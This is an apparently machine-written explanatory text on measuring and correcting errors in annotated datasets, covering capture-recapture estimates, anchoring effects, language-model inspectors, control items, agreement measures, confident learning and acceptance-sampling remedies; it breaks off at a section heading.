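Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a later catch are marked. Software engineers have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

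Suppose inspectors A and B independently check the same 400 images. A finds 20 defective images, B finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. A found 12 of B's 18, so A seems to catch about two-thirds of the defects. If A's 20 are two-thirds of the total, there are 30. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Among 400 images, inspector A found 20 defective ones and inspector B found 18. They had 12 in common, so together they found 20 + 18 − 12 = 26. The estimated total is 20 × 18/12 = 30, so they probably missed about four. The estimated error rate is therefore 30/400 = 7.5%, while A alone would have reported 5%. The Chapman formula, which works better for small counts, gives a total of (21 × 19)/13 − 1 = 29.7. Inspectors have to record which items they flagged, because their totals alone don't show the overlap.

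The estimate assumes that A is no more likely to find a defect because B found it. This is rarely true, since some defects are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose 40 images are defective, 20 with obvious defects that each inspector finds 90% of the time and 20 with subtle defects that each finds 10% of the time. On average:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images | 20 | 20 | 40 |
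| Found by A | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by B | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Missed by both | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

The formula gives 20 × 20/16.4 = 24.4 defective images, so the buyer would think the inspectors had missed about one when they had missed 16. If the buyer can sort defects by difficulty, estimating each group separately avoids much of this error. Otherwise, the result is best treated as a minimum.

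Wrong flags cause the opposite error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that appear in wildlife counts when a laboratory misreads a genetic sample. A ghost is never caught again, so it raises the estimate. If A wrongly flagged four more images that B passed, the estimate for the 400 images would rise from 30 to 24 × 18/12 = 36. An expert should therefore confirm the flags before anyone applies the formula.

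### The influence of the shown label

Most inspectors see the existing label and decide whether it is right. Accepting it takes less effort than working out the answer, and inspectors who see a plausible label can focus on evidence that supports it. Beck and colleagues adapted this explanation from research on people who check the coding of survey answers. Inspectors may also accept a strange label because they assume that the labels follow some logic they haven't understood.

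Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's labels affects annotators' choices. Crowd workers marked the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination, with five people for each excerpt. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, while a control group saw none. The majority's choices overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's suggestions in the control group, and with 81% to 87% when workers saw the suggestions. The majority found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

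This experiment shows that suggestions change labels, but not that they make them worse, because the themes had no agreed correct answer. The workers were also not experts. On factual tasks, the effect seems to vary. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that a suggested class clearly influenced people labelling objects in photographs from Pascal VOC, a general-purpose collection, and in kitchen scenes from another, COCO. The effect was weak or absent in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. The paper attributes the difference to how ambiguous the objects are. A buyer of pedestrian boxes therefore has less reason to worry about suggestions than a buyer of hate-speech labels.

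Inspectors can make frequent corrections and still not judge the work independently. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelled events in videos after a model had proposed segments. They accepted 24% of the segments unchanged and moved the boundaries of 65%, but deleted none. They may have improved the proposals without considering whether each segment should be there.

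Beck and colleagues also tested ways to make inspectors more critical. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. Requiring inspectors to enter the right value whenever they flagged an error made them flag less, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. Asking for a correction therefore helps prevent mistaken flags, but if missed defects are the greater worry, it is better for the inspector to mark errors and someone else to correct them. Inspectors with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Every group was shown a value to check, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many errors inspectors would have caught without one.

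### Checking a label or annotating afresh

In blind re-annotation, a second annotator labels each item without seeing the existing label, so that label can't influence the new one. Software then compares the two labels, and an expert resolves each difference. The expert is necessary because the new label is often the wrong one.

Suppose 16 of 200 images are defective. An inspector who sees the original boxes needs 40 seconds per image and catches 60% of the defects. An annotator who redraws the boxes needs two minutes per image and also gets 16 images wrong. Four of these have the same mistake as the original because both annotators misread the same rule. The two sets differ on 24 images, and the expert needs a minute to review each one.

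| Method | Time | Defective images found |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the shown boxes | 133 minutes | About 10 of 16 |
| Blind re-annotation and expert decision | 424 minutes | 12 of 16 |

If these assumed times are right, checking finds defects in much less time. The advantage depends on how much work checking saves. Drawing boxes takes time even when the right answer is obvious, but most of the effort in labelling text goes into reading it, which a checker must also do. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign that suggestions saved time.

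The two methods can also give nearly the same error rate. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports both checks on a collection of medical calculations. An audit of the existing answers found an error rate of 26.6%, and recomputing the answers independently gave at least 27.3%. The second figure is a minimum because the recomputation gave no reliable answer for 160 of the 1,047 test items. The similar totals make it less likely that seeing the existing answers caused the audit to miss a large share of the errors, though the two checks may not have found the same ones.

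A sensible compromise is to check the existing labels in the whole audit sample and re-annotate a random part of it without seeing those labels. The blind re-annotation measures how many defects the ordinary inspectors miss. This estimate needs data from several batches, because 80 images with an 8% error rate contain only about six defects. Alternatively, inspectors can commit to their own answer before they see the existing one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this approach with labels from a model.

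Blind re-annotation doesn't work for summaries, because two good summaries of the same text will differ. An inspector can still list the facts a summary must contain before reading it, and then look for each one.

### Language models as inspectors

Language models can inspect every item in a batch cheaply, which removes sampling error but leaves the inspector's own errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from published studies. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and cited page numbers to support the swapped contents. An inspector's citation therefore does not prove that the inspector checked the item.

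Detection rates mean little without the rate of wrong flags. Fox and colleagues measured both in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 156 clinical texts in which physicians had identified an error and 144 that were free of errors. With one prompt, the model caught 87.8% of the faulty texts but also flagged 52.8% of the error-free ones. When it was also asked to check for completeness, these figures rose to 96.8% and 72.9%. The model flagged more texts of both kinds but did not get better at telling them apart. With a stricter threshold that limited wrong flags to 10%, the best of their basic designs caught 51.3% of the faulty texts.

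The same researchers had more success with omissions when they had the model first list the facts in the transcript of a medical consultation and then check whether the note contained each one. The table includes two versions of this approach, one with several steps and one with a single prompt.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a panel of models on 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, that the author had also labelled. The panel caught 97.4% of the 190 faulty translations, but only 64.5% of its flags were right. That implies about 102 wrong flags among the 310 good translations, or 33%. If only major errors count, the rate falls to about 8%.

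The last two columns apply the formula for the observed rate to a good batch and a bad one:

| Inspection by language models | Defects caught | Good items flagged | Observed rate if 2% are defective | Observed rate if 8% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in clinical texts, strict threshold | 51.3% | 10% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Omissions in clinical notes, several steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
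| Omissions in clinical notes, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| Pali translations, all errors | 97.4% | 33% | 34% | 38% |
| Pali translations, major errors only | 93.4% | 8% | 9.5% | 14.6% |

None of these inspectors could apply a 5% limit directly. The multi-step omission check would pass both batches, and the others would fail both. The Pali panel is still useful for choosing which items a person should read, because it misses very little. The figures may not apply to other material, and the Pali labels came from one person.

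Wrong flags are less of a problem in some fields. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two experts reviewed 275 items from FOLIO, a dataset that translates English sentences into logical formulas, and found that 42.5% had a wrong formula. Google's Gemma model flagged only about 3% of the correct formulas as wrong. The paper reports that a method guided by the model reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed less than 20% of the items. Reviewing 20% of the items can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, from 57.5% to 77.5%, so the rest of the gain must come from replacement formulas that the model wrote and nobody reviewed.

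Seeing a label influences models too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 classify marketing campaign messages that an older model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 chose the right class for 21.6% of them when it saw only the message, and for 11.3% when the prompt also contained the old label and a note that this was a revision. In a separate set of messages, 17 of its 167 correct verdicts changed to a wrong label when the researchers put that label in the prompt. A warning to ignore such information reduced this to 7 of 163, but didn't help when the model scored a summary numerically. Leaving out the old label is more reliable, at least where the model can produce its own label and software can compare the two.

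Buyers also need to test a model on different items from those they used to improve it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, had two people label about 8,800 claims and other small units from the work of AI research agents, and used the agreed labels to refine an automatic checker three times. Labels like these help find a checker's faults, but once the checker has been adjusted to fit them, its score on them will be too high.

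### The RealCompanion audit

Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, used a model to audit a whole dataset and then checked the model's verdicts by hand. The dataset contains conversations between ten people and an AI companion. Each of its 1,533 main items pairs a message with a reference reply and the earlier messages that the reply depends on. Models had produced these labels and recorded reasons for them. A model not used in that work then graded every item.

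The inspecting model flagged 443 items as having a possible serious problem. People who read flagged items confirmed a defect in half to three-quarters of those they read, depending on the type of item. They also read 119 items without a serious flag and found no defects in the reference replies or the cited messages. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such defects among items without a serious flag is 3/119, or about 2.5%.

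The 2.5% that Behnam and colleagues call a limit on the miss rate is a limit on the share of unflagged items that are defective. The share of defects that the model missed could be higher. Roughly 1,090 items had no flag, so up to 27 of them could be defective. If half of the 443 flagged items were defective, the model caught about 222 defects and could have missed up to 27 more, or 11% of the 249 total. The limit also holds only if the 119 items were selected at random and the readers noticed every defect. If they noticed only 60%, the limit would rise to about 4.2%.

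The recorded reasons were much worse than the labels. In 25.8% of the items, the reason given for where the relevant information was located did not justify the answer, often because something described as missing from the recent messages was there. People read 40 of the flagged reasons and agreed that 34 were faulty. A separate check of the reference replies, which included repairs, found disagreements in only 7 of 1,533. A buyer who wants to train a model on the reasons as well as the labels would need to audit the reasons separately.

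The first version of the inspection instructions described one type of item incorrectly and gave no guidance on another. After the researchers corrected the instructions and ran the audit again, the number of items with a major finding fell from 952 to 633.

### When the inspecting model helped to write the data

A model that wrote a wrong label is likely to approve it later, because whatever caused the error can also affect the check. Asking the model to check the label again doesn't help much. Suppose 80% of labels are right, and a model approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. After one approval, the probability that a label is right rises from 80% to 92%. Two more approvals would raise it to 99% if they were independent. If the model just repeats its first answer, the probability stays at 92%.

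Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method which treats such approvals as independent can rate a wrong label as almost certainly right. In their example, several models choosing between two chatbot replies may all prefer the longer one. They propose software that tracks together whether the label is right and whether the inspectors share a bias, and decides when to stop asking for approval and get a new label or an expert's decision. In simulations with a strong shared bias, this reduced the combined cost of checks and wrong labels by 4.65% on average compared with tracking the two separately. The saving is modest, but a buyer can apply the main idea without the software by getting the next opinion from a different kind of source.

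Circular checking can also make results look better than they are. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car advertisements, a model re-annotated 5,440 records, and the researchers compared its labels with those from 44 annotator accounts. They removed two accounts that agreed poorly with the model and replaced those accounts' labels, which covered 30 records, with the model's. Agreement between people and the model then rose slightly, while agreement among people stayed the same. The removals were justified, because a manual review confirmed that both annotators had misunderstood the task. But replacing people's labels with the model's raises the measured agreement between them even if the model's labels are wrong.

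The effect can be much larger when a model helps to write the labels later used to evaluate it. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had.

Using an inspecting model from another company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since different models can learn the same tendencies from similar training data. Using one from the same company doesn't always cause bias, either. In the catalogue study, the inspecting model came from the same company as one of the four models that wrote the recommendations, and its average error was almost the same for that model's output as for the others'. These errors were measured against human labels, but the labelling form showed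 the inspecting model's verdict, which may have influenced the people who filled it in. A buyer who runs the same comparison should hide the verdict and include items that the inspecting model approved, because errors that both models share remain among those items.

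## Control items, agreement and automatic error flags

An annotator who misreads a rule may repeat the mistake in hundreds of items before the buyer audits the batch. Annotation companies and buyers therefore also run checks during production. They plant items with known answers, compare annotators with one another, and use software to flag labels that look wrong. These checks find problems earlier than an audit and often more cheaply, but none of them measures the error rate of the batch.

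### Planting items with known answers

A control item looks like ordinary work, but the buyer already knows the answer. Experts usually annotate these items in advance. Software then mixes them into each annotator's queue and compares the annotator's answers with the experts'.

Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes such a system for calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Three annotators transcribed the calls, translated them into English and extracted facts such as the diseases mentioned. Each batch of 30 recordings included three that doctors, administrators or a senior annotator had already annotated. The three annotators didn't know which recordings these were.

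Each task needed its own scoring method. The system counted wrong characters in transcripts, used a language model to compare the meaning of translations, and matched the extracted facts field by field. The pass marks, which Khan calls "educated guesses", were 85% for transcripts and 90% for the other two tasks. When a control item enters a batch, the system saves a copy of the expert's answer, so old scores don't change if a doctor later corrects that answer.

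Control items show how well each annotator works without an inspector having to judge the work again. But they leave the other 27 recordings unchecked. In Khan's project, a reviewer had to accept each one or send it back with comments.

### How many control items are enough?

Suppose a buyer wants to keep annotators who are right 95% of the time and retrain those who are right 85% of the time. This works like accepting or rejecting a batch. An annotator with error rate e answers n control items and passes with at most c wrong answers, which happens with probability

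P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to c

| Control items | Wrong answers allowed | Chance that the 95% annotator fails | Chance that the 85% annotator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 14% | 61% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 8% | 40% |
| 50 | 5 | 4% | 22% |
| 77 | 7 | 4% | 9% |

A test needs at least 77 control answers to keep the better annotator's risk of failing below 5% and the weaker one's chance of passing below 10%. At three control items per batch, that takes 26 batches, or 780 recordings. Khan's annotators could do at most two batches a day, so this would take 13 working days. Khan's scores give partial credit, so they provide more information than a right-or-wrong mark, but the result of a single batch is still very weak evidence of how good an annotator is.

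A well-known rule of thumb recommends far fewer. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, considered people who estimate quantities such as prices, and who may consistently guess too high or too low. The buyer uses the control items to correct each person's bias and then averages the answers. If each person answers ℓ items, of which k are control items, the expected squared error of the result is proportional to

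(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Too few control items make the bias estimates poor, and too many leave people little time for the items the buyer needs. The best number of control items, k, is close to the square root of ℓ, the number of items each person answers, so someone who answers 100 items should get about nine or ten. That number works well for correcting a bias but not for deciding whom to retrain, because an annotator who is right 85% of the time has a better than even chance of passing a ten-item test, as the table shows.

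### Control items that annotators recognise or find easy

Control items only work if annotators treat them like any other item. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when the pool of control items is small, the same ones come up repeatedly and workers flag them. Suppose the 85% annotator recognises half of the 77 control items and gets all of those right. The expected score rises to 92.5%, and the chance of passing rises from 9% to 78%. Buyers can reduce this risk by regularly adding new control items and retiring old ones.

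For the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), a collection of recordings labelled by emotion, studio directors chose control recordings whose emotion any attentive person should recognise. Each set of tasks included two of these, which can expose someone who isn't listening. Even if annotators don't recognise them as controls, such easy items can't show how well an attentive annotator distinguishes mild anger from frustration. The project also repeated one recording in each set to see whether annotators gave the same answer twice. A repeated item needs no known answer, but an annotator who makes the same mistake both times will pass.

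Control items need certain answers, and items with certain answers are usually easy. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied control items for annotators who choose the better of two chatbot replies. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred control items in the same format as the rest, and select them with a model that predicts which reply people will prefer. Among the 10% of items the model was most certain about, it predicted the human choice correctly over 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tested. It was less accurate on the full datasets, so annotators will probably score higher on such control items than on ordinary work.

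Easy items can still help identify weak annotators. In an experiment with 90 people, Liu and colleagues compared their hidden control items with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". They divided the annotators into those who answered every check correctly and those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on ordinary items between the two groups was larger when the checks were hidden control items. A buyer can therefore use easy control items to decide whose work to inspect first, but should not report scores on them as the accuracy of the data.

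### Agreement between annotators

When two people label the same items independently, their disagreements point to possible errors, and nobody needs to know the answers in advance. The share of items on which they agree can be misleading, though, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 200 comments:

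| | B: spam | B: not spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spam | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not spam | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 180 of the 200 comments, so pₒ = 0.90. Each labels 10% as spam, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the comments. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each labeled half the comments as spam and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

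Kappa helps find unclear rules, especially when the buyer calculates it separately for each label or pair of annotators, but it can't show who is right. Three annotators who mishear a muffled word the same way will agree perfectly, which is why Khan preferred control items for such a small team. Expertise doesn't always prevent shared errors. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't. The experts already knew the fact from other sources.

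Shared errors can raise agreement. Suppose two annotators each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the items and are both wrong on 1%. If half of each annotator's errors are shared, they agree on 90% and are both wrong on 5%. The buyer sees higher agreement, but the share of agreed labels that are wrong has risen from 1.2% to 5.6%.

Many projects aim for a kappa of at least 0.8, but such cut-offs are conventions. In their survey of dataset papers, Klie and colleagues call them arbitrary and without theoretical foundation, and list several competing scales. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports a kappa of 0.74 among its reviewers, using a version of the measure for more than two people. This is "substantial" on one scale, "fair to good" on another, and too low to be reliable on a third, which requires values above 0.8. The same level of disagreement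 gives a different kappa when the mix of labels changes, so comparing a kappa with those from earlier projects on similar material is more informative than rating it on a scale. Only 5% of the surveyed papers that reported agreement made such a comparison.

### Agreement as a filter: the personal-data project

Meena, Skubisz and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs*, used agreement to decide which work experts should review. Their annotators marked personal data, such as names, passport numbers and bank details, in over 40,000 texts from 13 combinations of language and country. The data fell into about 336 types because countries use different identity documents. Applicants had to score at least 85% on a test before joining production.

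In production, at least two annotators worked on each text. Software compared the type of data they had marked, its position and its exact wording. The project accepted work with at least 85% agreement, or a higher limit in some locales. Texts below 85% went to arbitration, where an expert chose the better version, corrected it if necessary, and recorded whether a label was missing, wrong or badly positioned.

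Experts reviewed all flagged cases in the small pilot and 50–80% of disagreements during training. In production, they reviewed only 10–15% of the data because review was slow and expensive. Each week, the team looked for the causes of disagreements and improved the guidelines. The most common confusions in production were between bank account and card numbers, and between ordinary dates and card expiry dates.

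The annotators improved a great deal in some locales. In Brazilian Portuguese, the share of texts in which an annotator found and correctly labelled all personal data rose from 11% in the pilot to 96% in production. But Meena and colleagues calculated these figures only from the 10–15% of texts that experts reviewed, and they don't explain how the experts chose them, so the results may not apply to the other texts.

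The filter also accepts mistakes that both annotators make. If neither knows what a national health number looks like, both will miss it and the software will record perfect agreement. A long text can also pass despite disagreements. If two annotators agree on 18 of 20 pieces of data, their agreement is about 90%, although at least one annotator is wrong about each of the other two. An expert review of randomly chosen accepted texts would show how often these errors get through.

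### Majority votes and the Dawid–Skene model

The usual way to settle on a final label is a majority vote, which gives every annotator the same weight. In Klie and colleagues' survey, 34% of the labelling papers reported using one, and another 46% didn't make their method clear. Only two papers used the main alternative, a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

The Dawid–Skene model estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator. This table shows how often the annotator gives each label to items of each true class. Nobody knows the true classes at the start, so the method estimates them together with the matrices. Ipeirotis (2011) describes the procedure in four steps:

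1. Choose a provisional label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional ones to estimate the confusion matrices.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to annotators whose labels are more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the model multiplies the share of items in a class by the probability that each annotator would give the observed label to an item of that class. Suppose 20% of comments are spam. Annotator A labels 98% of both classes correctly, while B and C recognise only 60% of spam and 90% of normal comments. A labels a comment as spam, and B and C disagree:

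- If it is spam: 0.2 × 0.98 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0314
- If it is not spam: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0130

The probability of spam is 0.0314/(0.0314 + 0.0130) = 71%, so the model sides with A against the majority.

A confusion matrix can also reveal a worker who hardly looks at the items. In an example from Ipeirotis, a worker sorting websites into classes G and X chose G for 99.9% of the sites in class G and 99.2% of those in class X. If 90% of the sites belonged to class G, this worker would be right 90% of the time without distinguishing between the classes. The model would give almost no weight to the worker's votes for G.

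Like majority voting, the model assumes that annotators make errors independently, since it multiplies their probabilities. If three of four annotators leave out scooter riders, the majority vote in step 1 is wrong, and step 2 counts the fourth annotator's correct labels as errors. Repeating the steps can then give less weight to the only annotator who understood the rule.

Control items help because the buyer can set their labels to the known answers while the model estimates the other labels. This corrects the mistake in labeling scooter riders only if some control items contain scooter riders. Otherwise, the buyer needs an inspector to check the final labels against the guidelines.

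### Rule checks

Rule checks can detect some errors without a second annotator by testing every item for combinations that can't be right, such as a box that extends beyond the edge of the image or a summary that cites page 6 of a five-page document. In Klie and colleagues' survey, 11% of papers with human annotation reported automatic checks of some kind.

The RVL-CDIP team used such rules when it replaced personal data in the scanned documents with invented values. Annotators had marked each piece of personal data and recorded its type. Software read the text inside each marked area and flagged the area if

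- it contained no words,
- the text looked like a date, but the recorded type was something other than a date of birth or an address,
- the text looked like a US Social Security number, but the recorded type was different,
- the type required digits, as a telephone number does, but there were none, or
- the type required words, as a place of birth does, but there were only digits and punctuation.

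Automatic checks take little enough computing to run on every item as soon as an annotator finishes it. They can't catch an error that looks plausible. If an annotator marks a hiring date as a date of birth, a rule that only checks whether the text is a date will accept it. A flag can also be wrong, for example because the software misread the scan, so a person should confirm it before anyone changes the label.

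### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for labels that conflict with what a model has learned from the rest of the data. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts, such as five. Train a model on four parts and have it predict the fifth, then repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that hasn't seen its label.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all items with that label. This average is the threshold for the class.
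3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If the most probable of these differs from the item's label, count the label as a suspected error.
4. Use these counts, scaled to the number of items with each label, to estimate how many labels are wrong.
5. Send the most suspicious items to a person.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for letters and 0.80 for memos. If a page is labeled "letter" but the model gives "memo" a probability of 0.85, the method flags it. If the model gives "memo" 0.70 and "letter" 0.30, neither class reaches its threshold and the page isn't counted. Each class has its own threshold because the model may be generally more confident about some classes than others.

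The method needs a model that has learned from mostly correct labels. It works best when errors are rare and scattered, because the model then learns the general pattern and the errors stand out. If most annotators make the same mistake, the model learns it too.

### What the flags missed in RVL-CDIP

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (October 2026) is a good test of confident learning because people had already reviewed the labels on all 40,000 test pages and found 11.8% of them wrong or doubtful. The team then applied confident learning to the same pages, using eleven models trained on the training set with its original labels.

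| | Range across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0–6.0% |
| Share of pages flagged | 2.2–6.6% |
| Share of flags that were right | 39.7–57.1% |
| Share of all wrong labels found | 10.5–22.8% |

The estimates were two to six times too low, and every model missed more than three-quarters of the wrong labels. The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors. A simpler rule that flagged every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found more, but only 23.5–38.4% of the wrong labels.

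The errors were hard to detect because they were systematic. Reviewers considered 30.7% of the "letter" labels on the test pages wrong or doubtful, and the method found only about one in eight of these. Of the "letter" labels that reviewers changed to another category across the whole collection, 84% became "memo". Models trained on such labels learn to classify many memos as letters.

Another example is a placeholder page reading "image not available online", which belongs in none of the 16 categories. Most copies in the collection were labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers the team trained on the original labels also predicted "advertisement" for each of the 54 copies in the test set, and their agreement made the wrong label look correct.

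The 11.8% is approximate because it includes 402 pages on which the reviewers stayed unsure, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed (kappa 0.74). But an earlier sample by the same researchers suggests that this uncertainty can't explain most of the gap. They checked 1,000 training pages from each category and found that 9.8% had a wrong label or more than one valid label, compared with 10.45% in the later review of all training pages. The sample estimate was therefore 0.7 percentage points too low, while the automatic estimates for the test pages were about 6 to 10 points too low.

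The flagged pages were still a good place to look for errors. One model, VGG-16, flagged 6.3% of the test pages, or about 2,500, and nearly 1,100 of these had a wrong or doubtful label. The same number of randomly chosen pages would have contained about 300 such labels. Correcting all 1,100 would still leave an error rate of about 9%.

### Using flags and a random sample together

Reviewers should use automatic error flags to choose which items to correct first, but estimate the error rate from a random sample, because flagged items don't represent the whole batch. A low score on control items shows whose work to inspect, and a disagreement between annotators shows which item needs an expert, but the error rate should still come from the random sample.

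For a batch of 2,000 street images, the buyer could proceed as follows:

1. Remove the control items, since their known answers would make the batch look better or worse than it is.
2. Draw 400 images at random from the rest, whether or not software has flagged them.
3. Have inspectors check the sample without seeing the flags.
4. Compare the defects they find with the flags.
5. Send the flagged images from the whole batch for correction.

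Suppose the inspectors find 24 defective images, or 6%, and the software had flagged six of them. The flags catch roughly a quarter of the defects, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 47%. If people correct every flagged defect in the batch, about 4.5% of the images will still be defective, which is too many for a buyer with a 2% limit.

The 18 unflagged defects are the most useful to study. If most of them involve scooter riders, the model has probably learned the annotators' mistake, so people will have to search the batch for scooters themselves.

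## Sending work back: correction, re-annotation and re-inspection

After an audit, the buyer has a verdict on the batch and a list of the defects in the sample. The buyer then chooses a remedy based on how many defects there are and what caused them.

### Choosing a remedy

Correcting only the defects in the sample does little to improve the batch. If inspectors check n of N items and every defect they find is repaired, the error rate falls on average from p to p × (1 − n/N). In a batch of 2,000 street images with 8% errors, a sample of 400 contains about 32 defective images. Repairing those leaves about 128 in the batch, an error rate of 6.4%. Repairing only the sample is reasonable for a batch that passed, but a failed batch also needs work on the items nobody inspected.

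The pattern of the defects is a guide to which work that should be:

| Pattern in the audit | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A few unrelated slips, and the batch passes | Correct the defects found |
| Too many unrelated slips, spread over all annotators | Have the same annotators check and correct the whole batch |
| Most defects come from one or two annotators | Give their items to others, and retrain or replace them |
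| Many annotators break the same clear rule | Retrain them, then search the batch for the cases the rule covers |
| Annotators and inspectors read the same rule differently | Rewrite the guidelines before anyone redoes the work |
| The raw material is unusable, such as blurred images or garbled text | Discard the items or repair the source |

Suppose the 2,000 images came from 20 annotators with 100 images each, and the sample of 400 has 20 from each. If two annotators account for 20 of the 32 defective images, half of their inspected work is defective, while the other 18 annotators have an error rate of 12/360, or 3.3%. Having the better annotators redo the 200 images from those two would take under seven hours at two minutes an image and should bring the batch's error rate down to about 3.3%. Redoing all 2,000 would take 67 hours.

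The new team's work needs its own record. ISO's current standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is meant for batches from one producer using one production process, and treats other producers separately.

Re-annotating a batch from scratch can leave more defects than correcting the existing labels. Suppose reviewers remove 60% of the defects when they correct a batch. A batch with 8% defective items then ends up with 3.2%, while a team that usually gets 8% wrong would produce about 8% again if it started over. With these figures, starting over gives better data only when more than 20% of the items were defective, because correction leaves 40% of the defects and 40% of 20% is 8%. Starting over also makes sense when the old labels would mislead the people correcting them.

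The same choice arises with written work. A summary with one wrong citation needs a small edit, but if the annotator misread the main source and based the whole summary on that misreading, rewriting it is usually quicker than correcting it.

Stopping a bad batch before it is finished is cheaper still. The Department of Defense's 1989 standard lets inspectors sample during production. If they reach the rejection number early, they reject what has been made so far, and a new batch begins only after someone has found and corrected the cause. In an annotation project, this means pausing the queue until the cause is corrected.

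### Average outgoing quality

If someone checks every item in each failed batch and repairs all the defects, inspection improves the data as well as assessing it. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes the same routine for office records. If the sample contains too many faulty records, every record from that period is checked, and staff redo the faulty ones.

The average error rate after this process is called the average outgoing quality. Despite the name, a higher figure is worse. If P is the chance that a batch with error rate p passes, then

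average outgoing quality = P × p × (N − n)/N

Failed batches contribute nothing to the average because they leave without defects. Batches that pass keep their defects, except for those in the sample, which someone has repaired. In NIST's example, N is 10,000, the sample is 52, and up to three defects are allowed. If 3% of the items are defective on arrival, 93% of the batches pass, and the result is 0.930 × 0.03 × 9,948/10,000 = 2.8%. (The handbook prints this as 0.00278, which should be 0.0278.)

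The next table applies the formula to that plan and to the earlier one that checks 175 of 1,000 comments and allows six defects:

| Error rate on arrival | Average afterwards: 52 of 10,000, up to 3 defects | Average afterwards: 175 of 1,000, up to 6 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 4% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| 6% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
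| 8% | 3.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.2% | practically zero |

Both curves rise and then fall. Good batches have few defects to begin with, and very bad batches also leave in good condition because almost all of them fail and go through a full check. The worst results come from mediocre batches, which often pass. The peak of each curve is the average outgoing quality limit, about 3.7% for the first plan and 1.8% for the second.

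The limit is an average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed it. If all of a supplier's batches arrive with 5% errors, the second plan reduces the average to 0.8%, but four in five batches leave with no errors and the rest leave with about 4.1%. A buyer who merges all the batches into one training set can rely on the average, but a buyer who uses one batch as the test set needs to check the consumer's risk instead.

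### When the correction is imperfect

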